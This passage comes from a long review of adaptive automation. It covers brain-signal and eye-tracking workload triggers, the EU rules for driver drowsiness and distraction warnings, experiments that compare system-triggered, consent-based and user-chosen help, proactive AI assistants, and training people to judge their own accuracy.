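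The researchers fitted the system to each person. Every student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, and a program identified the frequencies that best distinguished the two and set a personal threshold. In these practice data, it classified the signal correctly 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. During the test, the system averaged the index over 30 seconds, a period the researchers chose with controllers as a compromise between precision and speed.

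When the index passed the threshold, the system made the controller's work easier by changing the radar screen, without taking over any of the work. It hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector, showed only critical alerts, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio, and made collision warnings more noticeable.

Each student did two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive screen and one without. Each scenario began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. The adaptive screen came on more often in the hard part than in the easy part (*p* = 0.04, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work). Students also responded faster with it, on a combined measure of seven actions adjusted for the number of aircraft (*p* = 0.045). They rated their workload lower with it, but the difference was not significant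 (*p* = 0.068). Those ratings covered the whole scenario, including the easy part, which may have diluted any difference.

Brain activity followed a similar pattern. The workload index was higher in the hard part than in the easy part when the adaptive screen was off, but there was no detectable difference when it was on.

The trigger did broadly what the designers intended, but several of these results only just reach the usual standard for significance, and with 12 people they could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The experiment also compared the brain-triggered screen only with no help. Since the hard traffic always came in the last five minutes, a timer could have switched the screen at the right moment. A third scenario, with the adaptive screen always on or switched on by a timer, would have shown whether measuring brain activity added anything.

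The two EEG systems also treat theta differently, since more theta raises Aricò and colleagues' workload index but lowers the engagement index. Both may be right because the electrodes are in different places. But if theta rises across the whole head in an overloaded operator, the engagement index could fall as if the operator were bored, causing the system to hand back a task. Griffiths and colleagues say that physiological triggers in general can act before performance drops, but aren't necessarily reliable or valid measures of what a person's mind is doing.

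### Combining eye movements with events

A hybrid trigger uses one kind of evidence to cover the gaps in another. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues tested one that combined a critical event with a record of where the operator was looking. Participants supervised five simulated drones flying to targets among 18 hazard zones. Every four seconds, one of the zones moved. Drones took damage if they flew through a zone, which participants could prevent by giving a drone a new target or bending its path.

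The critical event was a drone's path crossing a hazard. From then on, the computer estimated every half second how likely the participant was to miss the danger. It used the time they had taken to look at the objects involved, the number of times they had looked at irrelevant ones, and the time left before the damage. When the estimate passed a threshold, the hazard flashed blue, but the participant still did the steering.

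Of the 22 people analyzed in the first experiment, half saw the correct hazard flash and half saw a randomly chosen hazard flash. The first group averaged 1.86 cases of damage and the second 3.95. This shows that participants used the flashes, but a flash in the wrong place distracts people, so some of the difference may come from the random flashes hurting the second group rather than the correct ones helping the first.

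The second experiment, with 45 people, compared the hybrid with a plain event trigger that made the hazard flash the moment a drone's path crossed it. The hybrid was more complicated but had no advantage. People averaged 3.77 cases of damage with it and 2.70 with the plain trigger, a difference that could be chance.

The timing of the flashes did affect how people failed. The plain trigger gave them about 41 seconds' warning. The hybrid gave about 27, because it first waited to see whether they would notice on their own. With the early warning, a larger share of failures came from people who looked at the drone in danger, decided to deal with something else first and didn't get back to it in time. With the late one, people seemed more likely never to look at the drone, though the evidence for that was weaker. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest giving later, more urgent warnings in complicated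 tasks, where people forget what they meant to do, and earlier ones in simple tasks that mostly involve noticing things.

Eye tracking can also fail in practice. Across the two experiments, the researchers had to drop 14 of 81 participants because the equipment recorded nothing or its data were too poor. A trigger that fails for one operator in six needs a fallback, and here the plain event trigger would have been adequate.

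### How often would the help be warranted?

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it intervenes. Suppose an operator is overloaded 5% of the time, and a detector catches 90% of the overloaded moments but gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, the operator is overloaded in 50, and the detector catches 45 of them. It also intervenes in 95 of the other 950. So 45 of its 140 interventions, or about 32%, are warranted.

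| Share of time overloaded | Overload detected | False alarms | Interventions that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 25% | 14% |

Halving the false alarms improves the result a great deal, while catching every overload barely improves it, because the operator rarely needs help. The last row shows the result for a detector that is right 75% of the time, both when the operator needs help and when they don't. Aricò and colleagues' detector had that accuracy overall in the practice data. Their test scenarios were one-third hard traffic by design, so its alarms were much more likely to be correct there than they would be on a quiet shift.

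How much this matters depends on the intervention. Tidying a radar screen six times too often is a small nuisance. Taking over the labelling that often would cause the kind of confusion Montgomery's students showed, and would sometimes give the aid work that the operator would have done better. If the intervention is only a warning, people may stop listening. Hinss and colleagues cite research in health care, mining and construction on *alert fatigue*, in which people become insensitive to safety alerts after hearing too many.

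A designer can cut false alarms by raising the threshold or by requiring the signal to last longer, but then the detector misses more overloads or reports them later. The right setting depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed or late detection, and better sensing cannot determine that.

### What cars in Europe have to detect

Millions of drivers are now getting triggers of this kind because Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new cars, vans, lorries and buses to have one system that warns of drowsiness and another that warns of distraction. Neither system has to take over any of the driving.

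*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out the EU's rules for drowsiness warning systems, which have applied since July 2022 to vehicles that can go faster than 70 km/h. The system has to detect drowsiness mainly from the way the vehicle moves. A tired driver tends to make fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and to wander more within the lane. The system switches on automatically above 70 km/h. Drivers can silence it, but the warnings come back the next time they start the vehicle.

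The warning has to come by level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, the nine-point scale that Anderson and colleagues' night-shift workers used. A car's steering data doesn't give a rating on that scale, so manufacturers have to show that their system's warnings match it, normally by asking drivers how sleepy they are.

At least ten people drive, on a road or in a simulator, and rate their sleepiness about every five minutes once they begin to show signs of it. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or after it is at least 7. If a driver's rating rises to 8 or more without a warning, that normally counts as a miss. To pass, the system must detect more than 40% of cases on average, or 35% in tests on an open road. A manufacturer can instead show statistically that detection is above 20% for nearly all drivers. The Commission says it set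 an attainable threshold because the technology was still fairly immature.

The test has no numerical limit on false alarms. The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors, but a system that went off every few minutes would easily meet the detection target. The test also leaves out participants who never produce either a correct warning or a missed one. This excludes drivers who stay alert throughout, who are the best people to test for false alarms.

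Some systems do much better than the minimum. In a project involving the testing company Applus+ Idiada, 35 tests aimed at level 8 on the same scale gave a detection rate of 94%, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

So engineers test a device meant to spare drivers from judging themselves by comparing its output with drivers' judgements of themselves. This is less circular than it sounds because test participants are trained on the scale and prompted for a rating every few minutes, while nobody prompts a driver on the way home. In Anderson and colleagues' study, prompted ratings predicted near-crashes well. But all of those near-crashes followed a rating of 7 or higher, so a system that waits for 8, as the rules allow, might be late for some of them.

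The test is more likely to go wrong with people who are chronically short of sleep. In the two-week sleep experiment, self-ratings levelled off while performance kept getting worse. If drivers in that condition rate themselves at 6, the test doesn't penalize a system for staying silent, and it counts a correct warning as a false alarm. Manufacturers may use EEG, eyelid closure or experts watching video of the driver instead of self-ratings, but they have to show that their threshold is equivalent to level 8 on the self-rating scale, so self-report remains the standard.

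*EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* (Norman, 2026) reports that the newer rules, on distraction, made warning systems mandatory in all new vehicles on 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) defines a zone in the lower part of the cabin that includes the driver's lap and usually the gear lever. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who looks into this zone for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. A car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h, and about 82 metres in 6 seconds at 49 km/h. Difficult conditions can add another 1.5 seconds. Drivers can switch the warnings off, but the system turns them back on the next time the car starts.

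The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the system camera-based. Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* points out that the law doesn't require a camera facing the driver, so manufacturers can detect where the driver is looking in another way.

These systems can be tested without asking drivers to rate their own distraction. A test driver stares at set points, such as a knee, the glove box and the infotainment screen, and an inspector checks whether the warning comes in time. The result is much easier to verify than in the drowsiness test, because anyone can see where a person is looking. But the test covers only where a driver looks, and a driver in a hands-free conversation can look straight ahead the entire time. In Horrey and colleagues' first track study, drivers doing sums on a hands-free phone made as many stopping errors as those holding a phone.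 Manufacturers may add measures of mental distraction, but the rules don't require any.

### Predicting who will catch the aid's mistakes

A system could also combine measuring with asking, by having people report how they feel and leaving the decision to a computer. Griffiths and colleagues studied whether such reports can predict how people will perform when an aid fails. They had 204 students manage simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions, with an aid for handling conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). The aid resolved conflicts by itself for half the students, while for the others it only highlighted pairs that might conflict and left them to act. In both groups it missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch unaided.

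The simulation paused every three minutes, and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the aid and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the average of each person's last two sets of ratings before a failure with that person's overall average to see how their state had changed. They used each person's average over all three sessions to compare participants.

With each one-point rise in workload above a person's own average, their odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who would otherwise catch 80% would catch about 70%. The odds fell by a factor of 1.40 with each one-point rise in fatigue and rose by a factor of 1.36 with each one-point rise in trust. Engagement predicted nothing in this combined analysis, and none of the four ratings predicted how quickly people reacted.

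Comparisons between people were less useful. Those who reported more fatigue than others did slightly worse, by a factor of 1.13 per point, but those who reported more workload did not. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in sleepy drivers, whose ratings followed their own steering well but were poor for comparing drivers. A trigger based on self-reports would therefore need a baseline of each person's usual answers.

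It would also need results that replicate better than these have so far. In 2022, Griffiths and colleagues ran much the same experiment with the aid that resolved conflicts by itself. In that experiment, reactions slowed as trust rose, especially among people who already trusted the aid a great deal. Reactions sped up as fatigue rose among people who weren't very tired, and workload made no difference. In the new study's matching group, the effects of trust and fatigue disappeared and workload did matter. Participants in the new study reported more fatigue and workload overall, which might explain some of the difference. But a designer who had read the first study might have built a system that stepped in when trust rose, whereas the new study's combined results suggest stepping in when it falls.

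Even a reliable prediction would not determine how the system should respond. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that more automation could help operators cope with rising demands, and that less could protect operators at risk of missing its failures. An operator who reports a high workload may well face both problems. In this experiment, participants whose aid resolved conflicts automatically took about 12 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed than participants whose aid only highlighted conflicts.

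## Does the team do better when the system decides?

However well a system measures its operator, its designer must still choose whether it acts by itself, asks first, or waits for the operator to press a button. These arrangements are hard to compare fairly because help comes at different times and in different amounts when the operator requests it than when the system triggers it, so a team may do better when the system decides simply because it gets more help.

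### One schedule of help for two people

Bailey and colleagues addressed this problem with *yoked control*, in which they paired each participant with another who got the same help at the same times but had no influence on it. Any difference between the two groups should therefore come from who controlled the help.

They ran two experiments and analysed data from 36 students in each. The students did three tasks at once in three 15-minute trials. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, held two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had failed to catch. Only the joystick task could be switched to automatic control. After each trial the screen went blank and the students reported the readings on five other displays, which tested how well they had kept track of the whole situation. They rated their workload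 at the end.

In the first experiment, the brain-signal loop switched the joystick task between manual and automatic for half the participants, and the others were their yoked partners. In the second, half the participants could press the space bar to make the joystick task automatic for ten seconds, as often as they needed to perform at their best. Their partners got the same ten-second breaks without requesting them.

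| | Brain signal | Partners of brain-signal group | Button | Partners of button group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Gauge faults caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload (of 100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

The brain-signal group did not differ reliably from its partners on any of these measures, with one exception. People whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation recalled the displays especially badly when working on somebody else's schedule.

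The button users made 43% more error with the fuel tanks than their partners and rated their workload 13 points higher. The other differences between them could be chance. Pressing the space bar can't have been much of a burden, because most people had the joystick task on automatic for only about 7% of the time, or about six presses in 15 minutes. The extra error and workload more likely came from having to keep checking how well they were tracking and whether a break was worth taking, which Bailey and colleagues describe as an extra task.

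The experiment can't show whether people also chose bad moments for their breaks. Button users might have gained something by timing breaks to suit themselves but lost more through the effort of deciding, and the comparison measures only the combined effect. An experimenter could separate the two in a later session by giving each person either the schedule they had chosen earlier or a stranger's. Neither would require any decisions, so if people did better on their own schedule, they must have chosen good moments.

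People who pressed the button more often also tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues suggest that calling for automation distracted them, but people who are struggling also have more reason to ask for help. The yoked partners could have helped to settle this, because if frequent switching makes people track worse, the partners of frequent callers should have tracked worse too. But the researchers ran this analysis only on the callers. They also seem to have counted each of 18 people's three trials as a separate case, although each person rated their workload only once. That would make the links look more certain than they are.

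Finally, they compared the brain-signal group with the button group and found a reliable difference only in workload, which was 15 points lower with the brain signal. The groups came from different experiments, so people weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. The brain-signal group probably also had far more automation, because its loop would have automated the task about half the time, and that alone could have lowered their workload. However, the two sets of partners had the same unequal amounts of automation and still rated their workload about equally (63.3 and 60.5), so the effort of deciding seems the better explanation. Letting the system decide saved people that effort, but these experiments provide no good evidence that it improved their results.

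### Four hours at a simulated plant

Deciding when to change the automation isn't always more tiring than letting the system decide. In a 2012 experiment, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated, highly automated industrial process and then ran it for four hours, partly in loud noise. The automation changed in response to particular events for some people and in response to their measured performance for others. The rest changed it themselves.

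None of the three arrangements produced clearly better performance. People who controlled the automation managed the process more actively and felt more confident in themselves. Workload, fatigue and anxiety were highest with the performance trigger, one way of letting the system decide. Perhaps people find it stressful to know that the machine will step in when their performance drops.

This seems to conflict with Bailey and colleagues' finding, but their students had practiced for only 20 minutes and had to keep a joystick moving while they decided. People who know a process well and mostly supervise it may have attention to spare for the decision. The comparison also had no yoked partners, and with about a dozen people per group it could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

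Pooling more studies has not settled whether teams do better when the system decides. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reports moderate benefits across 35 studies of automation that changes during a task, but the main figures combine changes made by the system with changes made by the user.

### Choosing how much help to have

People can also choose a level of help and keep it for a while. This takes fewer decisions than pressing a button every few minutes, but they may still choose the wrong level. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, had students tell short flashes of a line from longer ones, and short tones from longer ones. The aid was right 90% of the time. Thirty-six students could switch between four levels whenever they liked:

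1. The student answered without help.
2. The student answered, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own.
3. The student and the aid divided the work, with level 2 on the left side and level 4 on the right.
4. The aid answered, and the student had three seconds to veto it.

In a second experiment, the researchers assigned 32 other students to level 2 or level 4 for the whole session. These students generally performed better than those who had chosen their own levels, and Thropp and colleagues conclude that the control people want may not match what they need. They suggest that the students who chose may have done worse because managing the levels took effort, because they didn't recognise that they needed more help, or because they preferred a way of working that wasn't the most effective.

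The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers report no statistical test between the experiments and did not randomly assign people to choosing or not choosing. On the tones, the assigned students had an average *d′* (how well they told short from long) of 2.84 and the choosers 2.16, but the choosers' figure includes answers they gave before seeing the aid's answer. One of the line tasks has a separate figure for the choosers' final answers, 1.25, which is close to the assigned students' average of 1.37 on lines.

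The assigned students also had more help. All of them saw the aid's answers, and half had the level where the aid answered first, which gave better results than level 2. The choosers could work without the aid, and those who scored high on a questionnaire about controlling their attention did so about 30% of the time. So the difference may come from how much help people had rather than from the act of choosing. That would still be a reason not to let them choose, since they chose too little help. But if the designers had assigned everyone to level 1, the choosers would probably have done better than the assigned students.

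A simple calculation shows how much help people were turning down. An aid that is right on 90% of short items and 90% of long ones has a *d′* of

*z*(0.9) − *z*(0.1) = 2.56

Anyone who selected level 4 and never vetoed would have scored about that on both tasks. Students who chose their own level scored less than half as much on the lines. Even students assigned to level 4 averaged only 2.27 across lines and tones, so their vetoes must have lowered their scores overall. They could not choose their level, but they still had to judge each of the aid's answers.

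Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence about how much an aid should explain. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, they studied a decision aid for controlling uncrewed vehicles. People used the aid more accurately when it showed more of its reasoning, but letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting.

### Asking before taking over

A system can watch for trouble and still leave the decision to the operator. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a study of 24 Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a computer: switching off warning lights, tuning a radio to spoken instructions, tracking a moving circle and managing fuel.

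The system estimated the aviators' workload from a model rather than from measurements of their bodies. The model assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of demands, and the system used it to calculate workload over the last ten seconds and the next five. When the score rose above an upper limit, the system picked the task whose automation would reduce it most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back. The automation was deliberately mediocre, scoring about 80% on most tasks, which is about as good as a novice or slightly better.

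Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four arrangements. In the two with consent, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the two with forced changes, the system made the change and the aviator could not prevent or reverse it. One arrangement of each kind also had an on-screen panel showing the estimated workload and the limits the system was using.

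| | Forced, no panel | Consent, no panel | Forced, panel | Consent, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | 70% | 85% | 57% | 82% |
| Knowing current readings | 62% | 51% | 66% | 60% |
| Predicting what comes next | 21% | 36% | 72% | 54% |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload rating (of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

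Consent clearly improved understanding and the radio score, but it worsened the aviators' knowledge of current readings. The understanding scores came from questions that the aviators answered while the simulation was frozen. One example asked which tasks had recently been automatic, which people who had approved each change would find easier to remember.

The radio result is harder to dismiss because it is about the work itself. Vogl and colleagues think forced changes disrupted communication. Another possibility is that aviators could hand over the radio when they wanted to if changes required their consent. The radio was usually the task they did worst, so they had the most to gain from an aid that scored about 80% on it.

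Vogl and colleagues also conclude that consent improved trust, but the aviators' trust ratings were about the same with or without it. They did spend more time watching the automated fuel task when changes were forced, which the researchers interpret as distrust. The aviators may equally have been checking what had just happened, and some checking is sensible when an aid is wrong a fifth of the time.

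The report mainly concludes that the panel increased workload, and it recommends hiding such explanations when pilots are busy. That conclusion is based on a measure combining performance, bodily signals and ratings. The aviators' own workload ratings did not differ reliably with and without the panel. The averages in the table show that with the panel they multitasked more efficiently and were better at predicting what came next, which is the reverse of what the report's summary claims. They also scored slightly higher on the warning lights. Unless the report mislabelled these figures, the panel seems to have helped with several things and made it harder to understand the situation. Together with Tatasciore and colleagues' result, these findings are a poor basis for hiding explanations.

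Consent had no detectable effect on the combined measure of workload, whereas workload went up for Bailey and colleagues' button users. Responding to a coloured switch may be much less work than constantly deciding whether to press a button. But the aviators' system differed from the button in many other ways, and no aviator used the switches without suggestions. The forced version was also unusually harsh, and a system that makes a change but lets the pilot undo it might keep much of the benefit of consent.

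### Judging the offer

An operator who has to press a button for help must first notice that something is wrong. If the system offers help instead, the offer prompts them to consider whether they need it. Even an operator too absorbed in the screen to think about their own performance can see the offer when it appears as a switch turning red.

They then have to compare their own accuracy with the aid's, as before. Suppose their accuracy (*p*) has fallen from 85% to 55% and the aid's (*a*) is 75%. If they think they are still getting 80% right, they will refuse the offer. Asking for consent therefore helps people who wouldn't think to request the aid, but not those who consider it and decide wrongly. Studies of distracted and tired drivers suggest that many operators would know they were doing worse without knowing how much worse.

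The offer is evidence about *p*, since the system makes it when it detects signs of trouble. How much the operator should believe it depends on how often such offers are warranted. The detector from the earlier example catches 90% of overloads and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases without one. If the operator is overloaded 5% of the time, only 32% of its offers are warranted.

Suppose the operator labels 1,000 aircraft. The operator gets 85% right normally and 55% right when overloaded, and the aid always gets 75% right. The table gives the expected number of correct labels.

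| What happens when the detector signals overload | Overloaded 5% of the time | Overloaded 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the operator refuses every offer | 835.0 | 760.0 |
| The system takes over, or the operator accepts every offer | 834.5 | 807.0 |
| The operator accepts half the warranted offers and a fifth of the others | 837.6 | 785.6 |
| The operator accepts only warranted offers | 844.0 | 814.0 |

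When overload is rare, forced help does slightly more harm than good, because most of it comes when the operator is doing fine. In that case, even an operator who is mediocre at judging when to accept help does better than the system would by imposing it. When overload is common, the same operator loses more than 20 correct labels by refusing help the system would have imposed.

The general condition follows from counting both kinds of mistake. Let *w* be the share of offers that are warranted, *g* the gain from accepting a warranted one and *l* the loss from accepting an unwarranted one. The operator accepts a share *h* of the warranted offers and a share *f* of the others, and each offer costs *k* in time and attention. Asking is better than taking over when

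(1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)*l* > *w*(1 − *h*)*g* + *k*

The left side is the harm that the operator prevents by refusing unwarranted help. The right side is the benefit they lose by refusing warranted help, plus the loss from having to answer. If *k* is zero and overload is rare, as in the middle column of the table, asking is better as long as the operator accepts warranted offers at least as readily as unwarranted ones. If they are overloaded 30% of the time, asking is better only if they refuse no more than about 13% of the warranted offers, even if they refuse every unwarranted one.

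The case for asking is therefore weaker when the trigger is good, because the operator has fewer bad offers to catch. It is also weaker in urgent situations, where *g* is large. The example also makes consent look better than it should by treating *h* as a fixed skill. Warranted offers arrive when the operator is overloaded and has the least attention for judging them.

### Unasked help from AI assistants

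AI assistants increasingly offer help before anyone asks for it, which could save people the work of writing a request. But an assistant that can see only the user's screen has little evidence of whether the user needs help. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) notes that a pause in typing is an unreliable signal, because the person may be planning, reading or waiting for someone else. It also describes earlier findings that people often prefer a moderate amount of unsolicited help to none, but find frequent interruptions tiring and come to trust the assistant less.

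*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared three versions of an AI programming assistant. One responded only to requests, and the other two also stepped in unasked. Across 857 exchanges, programmers spent less time interpreting each of the assistant's actions when it could step in, possibly because its help fitted what they were doing. They felt more productive but also more disrupted. One of the two versions that stepped in also showed where it was working and kept its messages in separate threads. It disrupted programmers less often than the other, but their ratings of how disrupted they felt did not differ reliably between the two.

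Even good help can annoy people if it comes at the wrong time. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an AI support agent called PEARL, and four of them complained about its interruptions. One said it gave feedback after every change, even when they hadn't finished. Another said it told them the answer before they had asked. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the explanations they had asked for. Ten players are too few to show how common this reaction is, but their complaints suggest that waiting until the person has finished a step would help.

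Better timing may not be enough if people dislike what the offer implies about them. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) proposes that unrequested help can threaten a person's positive view of themselves, even if they would have received the same help by asking. Its experiments distinguish offering help, which the person must accept, from providing it automatically. If the proposal is right, some people will refuse a useful offer because accepting it would feel like admitting that they couldn't cope. In the condition above, *h* would fall for a reason unrelated to misjudging *p*, and a more accurate trigger would not raise it.

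Disruption, annoyance and wounded pride are real harms, but they don't show whether the person would have done better without the offer. Programmers who felt more productive may also have been wrong, as the developers in METR's first trial were. A stronger test would offer help at random moments to some people and at well-chosen moments to others, then compare their finished work.

### Who should have the last word?

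Some designers think the operator should be in charge because deciding can be made much easier than it was for Bailey and colleagues' students. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, compare the operator to a coach with a playbook, who can call a play by name because the players know its many steps. An operator could similarly give several uncrewed aircraft a mission by naming a standard plan, and add details only where they matter. For this to work, the operator and the automation need a shared model of how each task breaks down into smaller ones.

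Miller and Parasuraman argue that this kind of control can improve people's awareness of the situation and balance their workload. Operators can choose a play before a busy period, when they have time to think, and don't need to monitor their own performance every few seconds. They still have to foresee when they will need help. The paper describes a prototype and a scenario for using it, so its claims about workload are argued more than tested. In her review, Gloria Calhoun also favours designs that the operator adjusts.

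Another argument for leaving people in charge is that the system's evidence may be weaker than it seems. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) points out that the same bodily signals can come from a heavy workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor. Even a correct forecast that a pilot is about to make a mistake doesn't show that intervening would help, because the intervention changes the situation. Vogl, who also led the Army study, therefore considers doing nothing a legitimate choice and argues that a system's authority should depend on the strength of its evidence and the consequences of being wrong. By that standard, a system would need much less evidence to remove clutter from a display than to take over the controls.

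These arguments assume that the person can respond. A pilot who has lost consciousness can't press a button, choose a play or accept an offer, so in the condition above *h* is zero and asking is useless. Vogl and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler's 2014 argument that forced takeovers can be vital when a pilot is incapacitated or slow to respond. Although their own results favour consent, they accept this argument and would keep forced control for emergencies such as an imminent collision.

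Sometimes a person is conscious and competent but there isn't time to ask. This is why automatic emergency brakes in cars act without the driver's permission. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes a more unusual approach, in which a computer detects from brain signals that a pilot intends to move and carries out the action sooner than the pilot could. This might save time when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot would still make the decision, as long as the computer had read the signals correctly.

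The choice is difficult when the system can't determine why nobody has answered. A pilot who doesn't respond to an offer may be unconscious, too busy to look at it, or refusing. A system that treats silence as refusal will leave an unconscious pilot without help, but one that treats it as consent may take a task from a pilot who was managing well. A designer could have the system prompt the pilot first, repeat the prompt more insistently, and take over only if there is still no answer and little time left. A pilot who was just busy should then be able to take the task back at once, which the Army aviators could not do when the system forced a change.

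## Can people be made better judges of their own performance?

When a system offers help, the operator must still decide whether to accept it, so it is worth trying to improve the operator's judgement as well as the system's. Colombatto and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had done relatively little to improve people's use of AI by correcting their confidence in themselves. Some evidence supports four remedies: practice, feedback, explanations of how the aid works, and coaching on when to ask for help. A remedy can improve how people judge themselves without changing how they use an aid, or the reverse.

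| Remedy | Self-judgement | Use of the aid | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without scores | No clear change | Not tested | Somewhat better, from practice |
| Feedback on confidence | Confidence closer to accuracy | People more often sided with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI | Better, perhaps from extra practice |
| Explaining the aid's reasoning | Less overconfidence | More delegation | Better, but in one experiment still worse than the AI alone |
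| Coaching on when to ask | No detectable change where researchers measured it | More deliberate requests | No extra geometry learned, but better scores in fractions |

### Practice without a score

People who misjudge how badly a second task affects them might learn by doing both tasks repeatedly. In a small follow-up to the phone experiments, 12 drivers aged 20 to 24 visited a half-mile test track four times within two weeks. They tried to keep to the middle of the lane and pass the red-and-green clocks at the right moment, with and without mental arithmetic. Nobody told them their actual scores, but after each block they rated their own performance by marking a line that ran from total failure to perfect.

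By the last session, the drivers' arithmetic at the wheel had improved by almost 11% and their timing at the clocks by 7%, but their estimates of how much the tasks interfered with each other had not become reliably more accurate. They were too pessimistic, like the people in Finley and colleagues' study who predicted how much multitasking would hurt their performance. The drivers thought combining the tasks hurt their arithmetic nearly five times as much as it did, and their timing more than six times as much.

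The study is too small to show that practice doesn't help. With 12 people, a correlation between estimated and actual losses has to reach about 0.58 to be distinguishable from chance. The arithmetic also did not reliably worsen the driving, so the drivers had little decline to notice. But Unverricht (2019), in *Effects of Focal on Driver Calibration of Attention Maintenance Performance*, cites a much larger study by de Craen that followed 500 new drivers for two years. They overestimated their skill at the start, and two years on the road did not correct this.

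### Showing people how accurate they are

Feedback gives people the scores they don't get in ordinary practice. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared feedback with two other ways of correcting people's confidence. They had 241 people judge strangers' incomes, a task much like the one Li and colleagues used. Participants worked without an AI and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%.

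People in one group had to say why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another group could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group, the feedback group, did 20 extra cases before the main task. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. They then got a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. A control group had none of this.

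Feedback and arguing against oneself both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, on a measure that averages the gap across confidence levels. Betting did not reliably do so. Arguing against oneself was also more mentally demanding than the other methods. The control group's confidence matched its accuracy least well, but people in that group rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs. Operators who need this kind of training may therefore be the least likely to ask for it.

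In an experiment with 117 people, Ma and colleagues tested whether feedback also improved how well people used an AI. Half the participants had the feedback session first. Everyone then gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. The AI was right in 75% of cases.

The people who had received feedback ended up more accurate than both the control group and the AI. However, they were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, and the advice did not reliably improve on that. They had practised on 20 more cases than the control group, with the right answers shown, so they may simply have learned more about who earns what. A fairer comparison would have given the control group the same 20 cases and answers, without the comments on confidence.

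The extra practice also makes it hard to tell whether people used the AI better. Ma and colleagues found less under-reliance after feedback, meaning fewer wrong final answers when the AI was right. But people who start with more right answers will make fewer of these errors whatever they think of the AI. When the person and the AI initially disagreed, final accuracy was about the same with and without feedback. When the AI was wrong, people were just as likely to end up wrong with feedback as without it.

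One change in behaviour does seem to result from better self-judgement. When they disagreed with the AI, people who had received feedback more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's, which is close to the rule for delegation. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but increased them when the AI gave wrong answers with high confidence or right answers with low confidence. Correcting people's estimates of their own accuracy, *p*, is therefore of limited use if the aid gives them a misleading impression of its accuracy, *a*.

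### Why less bias may not be enough

Suppose feedback teaches Cara, the overconfident operator from the earlier example, to take 20 points off every rating. This removes her bias but doesn't change her sensitivity.

That is enough for her if the aid is right 75% of the time. Her ratings fall to 80% on the clear aircraft and 60% on the murky ones, so she now hands only the murky ones to the aid. This works only because she could already tell the two kinds apart.

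Another operator might be just as accurate but start with ratings of 92% and 88%. The same correction lowers these to 72% and 68%. Both are below 75%, so this operator hands over everything and adds nothing to the aid's performance. When the corrected ratings average 70%, they have to differ by more than ten points before the operator keeps the clear aircraft.

People can learn from an overall score that they should be less confident, but not which of their answers to doubt. They could learn that from feedback on individual answers if the hard cases have something recognisable in common, such as a weak radar return, but such feedback doesn't always work. In Fügener and colleagues' third experiment, people saw the right answer after every image and still delegated no better. Ma and colleagues did not report a separate measure of sensitivity, but they counted how often people were confidently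 wrong or hesitantly right, and feedback did not reliably reduce either.

Unverricht's experiment comes closer to separating the two. He gave 36 young drivers 45 minutes of training. Half used a program called FOCAL, which teaches drivers to keep glances away from the road under two seconds. Trainees switch between a video of the road and a map, then see how long they looked at the map. The other half read slides about driving rules. All 36 then drove four routes in a simulator while using a navigation app on a tablet.

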